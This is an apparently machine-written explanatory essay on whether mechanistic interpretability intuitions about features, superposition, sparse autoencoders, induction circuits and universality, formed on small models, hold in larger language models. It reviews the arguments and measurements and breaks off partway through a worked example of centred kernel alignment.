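# Whether interpretability intuitions from small and current models hold for larger models

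## What interpretability researchers mean by features, circuits and universality

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining the numbers it computes between input and output and the learned weights that produce them. Developers choose how a network learns but don't specify what it learns, so researchers have to reverse-engineer the result. They have mostly done this on small models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuit studies have concentrated on toy networks and on models such as GPT-2 Small, which has roughly 124 million parameters (learned weights), and Pythia-70M, which has roughly 70 million. The largest language models have thousands of times as many parameters.

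Researchers who do this kind of work develop mechanistic intuitions, which are expectations about what structure a network contains and which tests will expose a wrong explanation. Whether these expectations hold in larger models now matters in practice because AI systems have begun to do the research. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a system that takes a topic from a user, forms hypotheses, runs experiments using a library of 32 interpretability methods, checks the evidence and revises. General-purpose coding agents can also find circuits when instructed to, according to *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

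People have to decide whether to believe an interpretability agent's results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compares agents' explanations with those of human experts on six published circuit analyses. For a model much stronger than any that people have analysed, there may be no expert explanation to compare with, and people will judge the results using expectations formed on weaker systems. In a 2026 description of its automated alignment researchers, Anthropic cites a warning that people with flawed judgement can miss an automated researcher's errors when the task is hard to supervise.

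### The parts of a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each token starts as a vector (a list of numbers), and a stack of layers then edits that vector. A layer reads the vector, computes an update and adds the update on. Researchers call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

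$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector arriving from the layer below and $h'_\ell$ is the same vector after the attention update. Because the updates add, a researcher can write the final vector as a sum and ask how much each component put into it.

The attention term comes from several attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a longer list of hidden units, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the list back to the vector's original length. In "The quick brown fox", a head might carry information about "brown" to the position of "fox", and some neurons might respond to the combination.

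### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations, the numbers it computes for that input. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the token "dog", for which a model might represent "animal", "pet" and "has four legs".

A feature is often a direction in the activations, meaning a combination of the individual numbers in fixed proportions. If $\phi$ is the direction and $h$ the activation vector, the projection $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the feature is present. Adding a multiple of $\phi$ to the activations should then make the model behave as though the feature were stronger. Researchers call this steering. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing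 a request. Barez and colleagues use this case to caution that a direction that controls refusal need not be the only place where the model represents refusal, and need not fully explain how the model represents it.

In the simplest arrangement, every feature would have its own neuron, and some neurons come close to that. Others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) show a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs, among which they could find no hidden resemblance. Such neurons make the network's connections hard to interpret. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the connection between them combines 25 connections between meanings, which nobody can consider separately.

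Their explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting features overlap. In one layer of InceptionV1, they found a neuron that detects cars by responding to wheels below windows. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, instead of keeping a pure car detector. Later layers can still tell the two apart as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. There is room for the extra features because a space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are nearly so.

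Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons are consistent with it but don't prove it. Barez and colleagues cite work by Victor Lecomte and colleagues in which such neurons arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

If features overlap, reading neurons one by one will miss many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, separate network that researchers train to pull the features apart. Suppose a layer produces a vector of 1,000 numbers. The encoder half of the SAE turns it into a list of, say, 16,000 numbers, almost all of them zero. Each entry in the list is a latent, and each latent has its own learned direction in the original 1,000-dimensional space. The decoder half multiplies every active latent by its direction and adds the results, aiming to get back the vector it started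 from. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1, \qquad z = E(h)$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $D$ the decoder and $z$ the list of latent values. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises large latent values and so pushes most of them to zero, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. To guess what a latent stands for, a researcher (or a language model) reads the passages of text that activate it most.

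A latent is only a candidate for a feature, because training rewards sparsity, and sparse latents don't always match meaningful concepts. For example, a latent for words beginning with "e" may not activate on "elephant" because a separate elephant latent covers that case. SAE reconstructions are also inexact. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that replacing GPT-2 Small's activations with SAE reconstructions reduced performance by 10% when the SAEs were trained on data from the task and by 40% when they were trained on general text.

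### Circuits, and what ablation shows

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In *Zoom In*, the components were features joined by weights. Later researchers also counted whole attention heads and MLP layers as components.

The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated pattern. Suppose the text is "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D", where a tokenizer has split "Dursley" into three tokens. An attention head in an earlier layer marks each token with the one before it, so the position of "urs" carries the information "preceded by D". When the model reaches the last "D", a second head (the induction head) attends to that position and raises the probability of "urs". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) notes that the rule works for any two tokens, so the circuit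 runs a small algorithm and doesn't need memorised word pairs. The paper proposes that such heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its context. Its evidence is causal for small attention-only models and mainly correlational for large ones.

The causal evidence came largely from ablation, which means removing or zeroing a component and seeing what the model can no longer do. For example, in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) gave three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, sequences of random tokens in which patterns repeat inside larger patterns. All three learned to predict the sequences. When the researchers set the output of every induction head to zero, the two smaller models dropped to chance, while the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but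 stayed above chance. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of randomly chosen other heads, which had little or no effect.

The control rules out the possibility that removing that many heads of any kind would wreck the model, so the experiment shows that the models depend on induction heads for this task. It doesn't show how the heads do the task. In a second ablation, on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the team removed a single head that attends to the previous token, one layer below an induction head. In the textbook account, this head only passes on the previous token's identity, so removing it should have stopped the induction head from finding tokens that followed earlier matches. The induction head still found them, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick the ones from the right context. The two-head explanation that researchers took from toy models was correct but incomplete.

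### The universality hypothesis

Universality is the question of whether features and circuits found in one network also occur in others. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tested this on four image classifiers with the same architecture and training images but different random starting weights. The four reached nearly the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. The researchers then paired neurons across networks by how strongly their activations correlated over a large set of images. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3. The networks shared a core of features, but some rare features appeared in one network and not another. Groups of neurons could also match where individual neurons did not. For instance, one network might use six neurons to cover human faces where another uses five.

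Olah and colleagues stated the stronger version as the last of three claims they called speculative: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They found two kinds of neuron in four different image classifiers. Curve detectors respond to curved edges at a given angle, and high-low frequency detectors respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, as at the edge of an object against a blurred background. They described this evidence as anecdotal. They would not accept correlation alone as proof, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would correlate despite being different features. A proper test would require finding the same features over several layers of many models and showing that the same pattern of weights connects them.

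"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" suggests that if universality holds in full, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it mostly fails, they would have to study a handful of socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year. Some lessons might also carry over while others have to be learned from scratch. For language models, Rai and colleagues write that findings from toy models could extend to the largest ones if universality holds, but that each new model needs its own investigation if it doesn't.

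Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, the hypothesis that models arrive at the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, the hypothesis that the internal representations themselves converge. They think the evidence is better for the weak form. The distinction matters for interpretability tools because a direction or an SAE fitted to one model's activations can't be used directly in another model that runs the same algorithm in different coordinates.

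### When two circuits count as the same

To claim that two models contain "the same circuit", researchers need a standard for what counts as the same. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) treats this as a sampling problem. Researchers study a model instance, which has one architecture, one set of initial weights and one training dataset, but they usually draw conclusions about language models in general. Nobody has defined that population or drawn a representative sample from it. The models available for study are those that some company or laboratory had a reason to build.

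In a companion essay, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a paper reporting that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a small model keep track of which adjectives belong to which noun. Retrain the model from new random weights and there is no reason to expect the job to fall to heads 1 and 2 again, since the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Something else has to carry over if the finding is to mean anything for other models. Trott proposes five candidates, which the same imaginary "noun-phrase heads" can illustrate:

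- Functional: removing the heads spoils the matching of adjectives to nouns in both models.
- Developmental: the heads appear in both models after about two billion tokens of training.
- Positional: the heads sit about halfway up the stack of layers in both.
- Relational: in both models the heads take their input from heads that attend to the previous token.
- Configurational: the heads' weights have the same geometric form, or occupy corresponding regions of the space of possible weights.

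Trott thinks only functional agreement is strictly necessary for a claim of sameness. Agreement on the other axes makes the claim more specific, but it can be stronger on one axis than another. In his test of heads that attend to the preceding token, timing agreed closely across models, but position agreed much less. Induction heads show good agreement on the first four axes, but he knew of no study on the configurational axis. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) have since described a simple structure in the weights that implement an induction head, in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They found that three dimensions of weight space account for the head's emergence in training. They used a minimal task and a modified transformer, so this structure still has to be compared across ordinary language models.

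If software could find the circuits in any new model, researchers would not need to guess them from older models. Trott argues that they would still need a vocabulary for describing how the models they had studied resemble each other. Anyone reading the software's output would also have to judge whether it is plausible, and that judgment would depend on what researchers had found in other models.

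### Three kinds of intuition

Some of these expectations are narrow, such as that a language model will contain an induction circuit. Others concern the general form of what a network learns: that features are directions, that only a few are active at once, and that they overlap. The linear representation hypothesis, that models represent concepts as directions, is one of these general claims. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which some concepts are represented linearly, from a strong version, in which all are. The success of probes and steering supports the weak version, but the strong version is false for some models.

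The remaining expectations are about method, specifically which control will expose a false explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper points to similar results in AI, where several common methods, including sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses, can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A researcher who knows this will ask for the same analysis on an untrained network, just as Saanum's team zeroed random heads as a control for zeroing the induction heads.

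Evidence against one kind of claim does not necessarily count against the others. A larger model could lack a familiar circuit and still store its features as overlapping directions, and the random-head control makes sense for any circuit. Claims about method therefore seem the most likely to hold in a different model, but they could still fail. Researchers learned which controls matter on tasks chosen for their simplicity, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* repeats a warning from Sharkey's group that this "streetlight interpretability" may produce methods as well as findings that fail on harder and more safety-relevant behaviour.

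### Four meanings of "larger"

"Larger" most plainly means having more parameters, but it can also mean being more capable. The Pythia models, a family built for research, come close to isolating parameter count because the different sizes were trained on the same data. Parameter count tracks capability only loosely. For example, the biggest GPT-2 from 2019 and the Qwen2.5 model that Saanum's team used both have about 1.5 billion parameters, but the Qwen2.5 model is far more capable.

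Newer models also tend to differ in architecture. In the original transformer, each attention head has its own set of weights, while in grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 uses, groups of heads share some of them. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token to a few groups of neurons, whereas a dense model uses all its neurons on every token. These choices can affect a model's circuits more than its size does. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) found that on three tasks the circuits in grouped-query models were concentrated in one or two heads, while those in models with the original design were spread over tens to hundreds. The original design's circuits also shifted between easy and hard inputs. Someone who compared a small model of the older design with a large grouped-query model could easily mistake this effect of architecture for an effect of scale.

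Finally, larger models are usually trained differently, with more text, other languages, and further rounds that teach them to hold a conversation or solve problems. Some features survive a change of data. For example, Olah and colleagues saw the same low-level detectors in classifiers trained on photographs of places instead of objects. GPT-2 Small and a frontier model of 2026 differ in all four respects, so if a circuit from the first is missing in the second, a researcher cannot tell from that comparison alone which difference is responsible.

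## Arguments for and against expecting the same mechanisms in larger models

Some researchers expect neural networks to grow more alike as they improve, which would make findings from one strong model a good guide to others. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) presents the best-known version of this view. It proposes that networks with different designs and training data, including some trained only on images and some only on text, are converging on a shared statistical model of the world. The name comes from Plato's cave, because training data are like the shadows the prisoners see instead of real objects.

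The hypothesis concerns which inputs a network treats as similar. If $f(x)$ is the vector that a network assigns to input $x$, its kernel is the table of inner products between all pairs of inputs:

$$K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle$$

Two networks can have the same kernel without sharing a single neuron. Rotating all of a network's vectors together can change every number in them but leaves their inner products unchanged.

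### Three arguments for convergence

Huh and colleagues' multitask argument is that every training example and every task rules out some representations, so fewer representations can serve a thousand tasks than ten. A network that only has to tell cats from cars can look for wheels, but that isn't enough if it also has to name breeds and judge distances. The argument rests on data and tasks, and size matters only because a network needs enough capacity to meet all the demands at once. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) also concludes, from a separate theory, that task diversity is the key factor. However, the remaining representations could still fall into several quite different groups.

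According to the capacity argument, if there is a best representation for the training objective, larger networks can converge on it because they have the capacity to express it. Small networks may not, so they settle on different approximations. Convergence also requires enough data and a training procedure that finds the optimum. If several representations are equally good, larger networks can express all of them and may still differ in which one they learn.

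Huh and colleagues accept that a larger network can fit the same data in more ways, and that a billion-parameter network might detect dogs quite differently from a million-parameter one. Their simplicity argument is that training favours simple fits and that this bias gets stronger as networks grow. The argument depends on the bias getting stronger. If it stayed the same while the number of possible solutions grew, larger networks could become less alike.

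Training alone can make different networks converge on the same representation, though this has been proved only for a very simple setting. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, study deep linear networks, which are stacks of layers with no nonlinear functions between them. They show that two such networks with different widths, depths and training data learn the same representation up to a rotation, if both are trained by stochastic gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting weights on small random batches). According to *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), this holds for any starting weights, as long as the layers are wide enough. Most weight settings that minimise the loss don't produce matching representations, so the convergence can't be due to a lack of other solutions.

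The theorem is weak evidence about circuits. It applies to deep linear networks, which can compute only linear functions. It also has every layer of one network matching every layer of the other, whereas the layers of a language model do different work at different depths. Ziyin and Chuang also find at least six ways the convergence can break.

Huh and colleagues also offer a candidate for what networks converge to. They imagine a learner that predicts which observations tend to occur close together. Up to a constant, its best kernel is the pointwise mutual information:

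$$K(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)}$$

Here $P(a \mid b)$ is the probability of seeing $a$ near $b$. If $a$ makes up 1% of all observations but 50% of those near $b$, the value is $\log 50$, or about 3.9. A learner that sees pictures and a learner that reads text will arrive at the same numbers if every event has exactly one picture and one description. Real captions leave out most of a picture, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* states that its proof strictly covers only the one-to-one case and that systems built for one narrow purpose may not converge. In its measurements, agreement between language and vision models rose with capability but reached only 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that model scale can itself inflate such scores.

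Even if the hypothesis is right, it mostly supports generalizing from one strong model to another. Huh and colleagues write that "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way." If GPT-2 Small is weak in its own way, studying it may reveal little about a frontier model, even if frontier models resemble one another. Expectations based on today's strongest open models should then hold up better than those based on toy networks.

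### Olah's curve

Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (AGI is artificial general intelligence) describes how Olah, the lead author of *Zoom In*, sees interpretability changing with a model's strength. Hubinger, who stressed that the account was his own interpretation, presents this view as a curve of interpretability plotted against strength.

The interpretability curve starts high, because people can read the coefficients of a very simple model such as a linear regression. It then drops, which Olah attributes to models lacking the capacity to express the concepts they need and using confused ones instead. The curve rises again as models get stronger and their concepts become crisper. Around human-level performance it falls again, because the concepts are still crisp but have become alien to people.

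To confirm the first drop, researchers would have to show that lack of capacity causes the confusion. They could train networks of increasing width on the same data and check whether the wide networks have several components with one meaning each where the narrow ones have a single component that responds to a mixture.

Olah's example of the rise is that InceptionV1 is more interpretable than AlexNet, an earlier and less accurate image classifier. This is evidence about capability rather than parameter count, since InceptionV1 has only about a tenth as many parameters. The two models also differ in architecture. A better test would compare models from one family, have people describe components based on some inputs, and score how well the descriptions predict activations on new inputs. It would need random directions as a control, because people can find patterns in those too. *Feature Superposition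 in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2021 experiment in which Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators look at the sentences that most strongly activated a direction in the language model BERT. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences for the model's own coordinates and in 82% of the sets for random directions.

The final decline in interpretability would be the hardest to establish, because when people can't describe a component, the concept may be alien or the method may have failed to isolate it. The best evidence would be a component that several models share, that affects their outputs consistently, and that people still can't describe after serious effort. Hubinger thinks the decline may only reflect the limits of a human overseer, and that interpretability could keep rising or level off if an AI assisted the overseer. People would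 then have to decide whether to trust the AI's interpretation.

### A toy model of superposition

Olah's explanation for the middle of the curve is that models have too little room for their concepts. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper that Olah co-wrote, study this shortage in a network small enough to understand completely. It takes a list $x$ of $n$ feature values, squeezes it into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and tries to rebuild the list:

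$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that stores feature $i$, $b$ is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

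Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like the sum of two terms:

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

The first term falls as the network stores more features. The second is interference, which rises when the features' directions overlap. In this linear version, overlap never lowers the sum of the two terms, so the network keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest. Adding a ReLU makes overlap less harmful. If only one feature is active, the ReLU removes any negative interference, and a negative offset can cancel small positive amounts. Sparse features are seldom active together, so the remaining errors are rare. With five features and two dimensions, the trained network stored two features when they were dense, four at 80% sparsity and all five at 90%.

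Shi and colleagues work through a case with two features and one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The network stores $h = x_1 - x_2$, then reads $x_1$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $x_2$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. This works unless both features are 1, when $h$ is 0 and the network outputs 0 for both, so the expected loss is $2p^2$. The network could instead store $x_1$ perfectly and always output 0 for $x_2$, with an expected loss of $p$. Sharing the dimension gives a lower expected loss than dropping a feature when $p$ is 0.1 (0.02 versus 0.1), but a higher one when $p$ is 0.6 (0.72 versus 0.6).

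Importance is easy to add. If errors on $x_2$ count only $r$ times as much as errors on $x_1$, sharing costs $(1+r)p^2$ and dropping $x_2$ costs $rp$, so sharing wins when

$$p < \frac{r}{1+r}$$

With $r = 0.1$ and $p = 0.1$, the loss is 0.011 if the network keeps the feature and 0.010 if it drops it, so dropping it is slightly better. If both features become half as common, the losses fall to 0.00275 and 0.005, and keeping it is better.

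In this example, a linear probe on $h$ can explain only half of the variance in $x_1$, however rare the features are, while the ReLU recovers $x_1$ almost perfectly once the features are rare enough. A poor score from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a feature.

### What happens when the model gets wider

In the two-feature case, a second dimension ends the conflict, because each feature can have its own. For larger cases, suppose that the network stores all $n$ features as directions of length 1. The table of their inner products has $n$ ones on its diagonal and at most $m$ nonzero eigenvalues, which must add up to $n$. The sum of all the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, and this is smallest when each eigenvalue is $n/m$, which gives $n^2/m$. Taking away the diagonal leaves the bound that Shi and colleagues state:

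$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{n(n-m)}{m}$$

Divided among $n$ features, this is a minimum interference of $n/m - 1$ for each.

| Features $n$ | Width $m$ | Minimum interference per feature | Average squared overlap per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 9 | 0.0090 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9 | 0.0009 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 99 | 0.0010 |

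If the number of features is fixed, widening the model steadily reduces interference between them and eventually makes superposition unnecessary. If the number of features and the width both grow tenfold, any two features overlap a tenth as much, but each feature has ten times as many others to overlap with, so its total interference stays the same. If the number of features grows faster than the width, the total rises.

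The noise in reading a feature also depends on how many other features are active. For independent on-or-off features, the variance of the interference is about $p(n/m - 1)$, where $p$ is the probability that a feature is active, $n$ is the number of features and $m$ is the width. If 20 features are active on an average token, the variance is about 0.18 with 1,000 features and a width of 100. With 10,000 features and a width of 1,000, it is about 0.018, because each feature is active a tenth as often. A larger model could therefore represent as many features per dimension as a smaller one and still be easier to read.

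These figures assume that the network stores every feature, but it may not. Elhage and colleagues found that when features far outnumber dimensions, doubling the width doubles the number of features the network learns. The wider network uses the extra dimensions for features that the narrower one dropped, so its features stay just as crowded until there are no more to add.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) varied a network's width $m$ while keeping the number of features fixed, and used weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, to control how much superposition formed. The network stored only the most frequent features when superposition was weak, but all of them when it was strong. In the strong case, the average squared overlap between well-represented features fell roughly as $1/m$. They then examined four families of open language models,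 from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature. Overlaps in the matrix that turns the final vector into token predictions also fell roughly as $1/m$.

That is good evidence for the case where the number of features stays fixed, since a vocabulary doesn't have to grow with the model. It doesn't show how many abstract features the middle layers hold. Liu and colleagues also note that developers seem to have scaled models from 70 to 700 billion parameters mostly by adding depth, which the toy model doesn't have.

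Elhage and colleagues left open whether superposition disappears with scale, continues to affect a constant fraction of the represented features, or increases. One of their working definitions treats a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which fits best with superposition disappearing. But they point out that language models contain information about people whose names presumably appear in fewer than one in a million tokens. With so many rare things to represent, a wider language model seems unlikely to run out of useful features soon.

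Lecomte's team found that neurons can be polysemantic even in a model with enough neurons to give each feature its own. If two features each lie along a separate neuron and the network rotates both directions by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, although the directions are still orthogonal. In 2026, researchers still disagreed about how far superposition explains the neurons of real language models.

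### Reasons to expect different mechanisms

Similar representations don't guarantee similar computations. To add 36 and 59, one model could add the columns and carry, while another adds 60 to 36 and subtracts 1. Both could represent the two numbers and the answer in the same way. Trott suggests that if the Platonic hypothesis is correct, we might also expect larger and better models to converge on more similar mechanisms, but this requires the extra premise that few algorithms can solve a given task. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, suggest that arithmetic allows few correct algorithms, while science and commonsense questions allow several valid lines of reasoning. They propose this to explain a pattern they had already found in their similarity scores. Even for arithmetic, researchers have found more than one algorithm in small networks that add numbers on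 a clock face.

Extra capacity also allows redundancy. A small model may have space for only one copy of a mechanism, whereas a large one can have a spare copy or divide the job between components that handle different contexts. In the toy model, once there are more dimensions than features, many arrangements of the weights reach the same minimum loss. Redundancy would make ablation misleading, because if either of two heads can do a job alone, a researcher who removes them one at a time will see no change and conclude that neither matters. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that stayed above chance without its induction heads may have had a backup, or it may have been using a different method alongside them.

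A large model that solves a problem on which a small one fails must contain something the small one lacks, though this could be a new combination of familiar parts. More depth gives a model more steps in which to build one result on another. Width matters more for computing features than for storing them, so a small model could be wide enough to store the results of a computation but too narrow to carry it out. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit on certain families of sparse yes-or-no tasks. Storing $n$ of the answers takes a number of dimensions that grows only with $\log n$, but a network of width $m$ and fixed depth can compute at most on the order of $m^2/\log m$ of them.

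### Predictions that evidence can check

These arguments lead to different expectations about what researchers should find:

- **Similarity between models.** If tasks drive convergence, models of one size should become more alike as their training data broaden. If capacity drives it, models with the same data should become more alike as they grow.
- **Known circuits.** If mechanisms carry over, larger models should contain the same parts connected in the same way. If redundancy grows, removing one component should matter less in larger models, while removing the whole group should still do damage.
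- **One task at several sizes.** A simplicity bias that strengthens with size should lead larger networks to settle on one algorithm. If extra capacity mainly adds options, their algorithms should become more varied.
- **Sparse autoencoders.** If the number of features is fixed, the number of distinct, useful latents should level off in larger models. If wider models store more features, it should keep rising.
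- **Single neurons.** On Olah's curve, neurons should get easier to describe as models approach human ability. In the toy model, superposition eases only if width catches up with the number of features. Elhage and colleagues also expect less of it in mixture-of-experts models, which can afford more neurons because most of them stay idle on any given token.
- **New capabilities.** If large models reuse familiar parts, researchers should find weaker versions of their mechanisms in smaller models. If they don't, some mechanisms will have no smaller counterpart to study.

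## Measured similarity between different models

The most favourable test of universality is to train the same network several times and look for the same neurons in each copy. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) did this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, using five copies of GPT-2 with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. They chose this small change to get a rough upper limit on how much similarity to expect after larger ones, such as a different model size or dataset.

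For every neuron in one copy, the researchers correlated its activations with those of every neuron in another copy over 100 million tokens, and kept the highest correlation. With tens of thousands of candidates, some neuron will match fairly well by luck. They therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of the other copy, and subtracted the result. The difference is the neuron's excess correlation:

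$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} \Big( \max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{ij}^{m} \Big)$$

Here $M$ is the set of other copies, $\rho_{ij}^m$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of copy $m$, and $\bar{\rho}_{ij}^m$ is that correlation after mixing. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they say no principled threshold exists. In GPT-2 Medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons exceeded 0.5.

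These few neurons were unusually easy to understand. They were off most of the time and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to a single thing. One activated when the previous token contained a comma, another activated in medical text, and a third lowered the probability that the next token would be a year. A neuron that matched well in one copy also tended to match well in the other three.

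Model size alone doesn't explain the differences in the proportion of universal neurons. The proportion was 4.16% in GPT-2 Small and just over 1% in the larger GPT-2 Medium, but it was also only 1.26% in Pythia-160M, which is about as small as GPT-2 Small.

Almost none of the descriptions written for one GPT-2 model's neurons would fit the neurons of a retrained copy. The two models may still have learned the same features, because networks can spread the same feature over their neurons in different ways. To check whether they have, researchers have compared directions instead of neurons.

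### Comparing sparse-autoencoder latents

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, while most SAE latents had a clearer meaning. The team left open whether models are really made of features or features are just a convenient description. But they also compared latents between two such transformers, and thought the similarities suggested that features "have some existence beyond individual models."

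Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, extended the comparison to a different architecture, Mamba, which reads tokens into a running state instead of using attention to look back at them. They trained SAEs on every layer of a 130-million-parameter Mamba model and of Pythia-160M, two models with the same training dataset and tokenizer. For each Pythia latent, they then searched all the Mamba latents for the one with the most similar activations.

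The best matches between Pythia and Mamba SAE latents had an average correlation of 0.74. For comparison, the same search gave an average of 0.76 between two Pythia models with different random seeds, and 0.81 between two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model. So most of the shortfall from a perfect 1 appears even when the language model doesn't change, and switching architecture lowers the average by only 0.02 more than switching seed. A search that used neurons instead of latents found almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba.

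However, the latents that matched most closely, with correlations near 1, were typically simple ones that responded to one particular token, such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a word ending. Latents for more complex ideas mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and the worst matches were usually uninterpretable. Any model that predicts text has to tell commas from full stops, so two models can share thousands of simple latents without reasoning in similar ways.

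In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) asked whether latents also have the same arrangement in different models, for example whether the directions for "king" and "queen" are close together in one model if they are close together in another. They first paired latents by how strongly their activations correlated, then compared the two sets of directions using two scores. SVCCA (singular value canonical correlation analysis) finds combinations of coordinates that vary together across the paired latents and averages their correlations. RSA (representational similarity analysis) checks whether latents that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other.

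One of the study's comparisons is between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two sizes in the same family. For one pair of middle layers, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when latents were paired at random. The RSA score was 0.195, much lower but still far above chance. The models therefore shared a broad arrangement of latents more than the exact distances between them.

These scores apply only to a selected part of each dictionary. Lan and colleagues removed latents for punctuation and blank space, kept only pairs that shared a word among their five most activating tokens, and dropped latents that matched more than one partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs. The result also depended on how well the SAEs were trained. With SAEs trained on 100 million tokens, only 2 to 4% of pairs remained, compared with 20 to 30% for ready-made SAEs trained on about 8 billion tokens. A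 low score could mean that the models differ or that the SAEs are poor.

As a control, the team compared SAEs from the trained Pythia-70M with SAEs from a version with random weights and found little similarity, so the arrangement of latents in a trained model doesn't come from the text alone. This control leaves open whether two random networks would resemble each other, which matters for the most common measure of similarity.

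### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models without matching up any of their parts. Suppose that $X$ is a table of one model's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each number in the vector, and that $Y$ is the same for a second model. After subtracting the average from each column, the score is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

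where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the two models agree about which inputs are similar. It works for models of different widths, and it doesn't change if one model's activations are all rotated together or multiplied by a constant.

Imagine four inputs with two properties:

| | Cat | Horse | Scooter | Truck |
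|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal (1) or vehicle (−1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Large (1) or small (−1) | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

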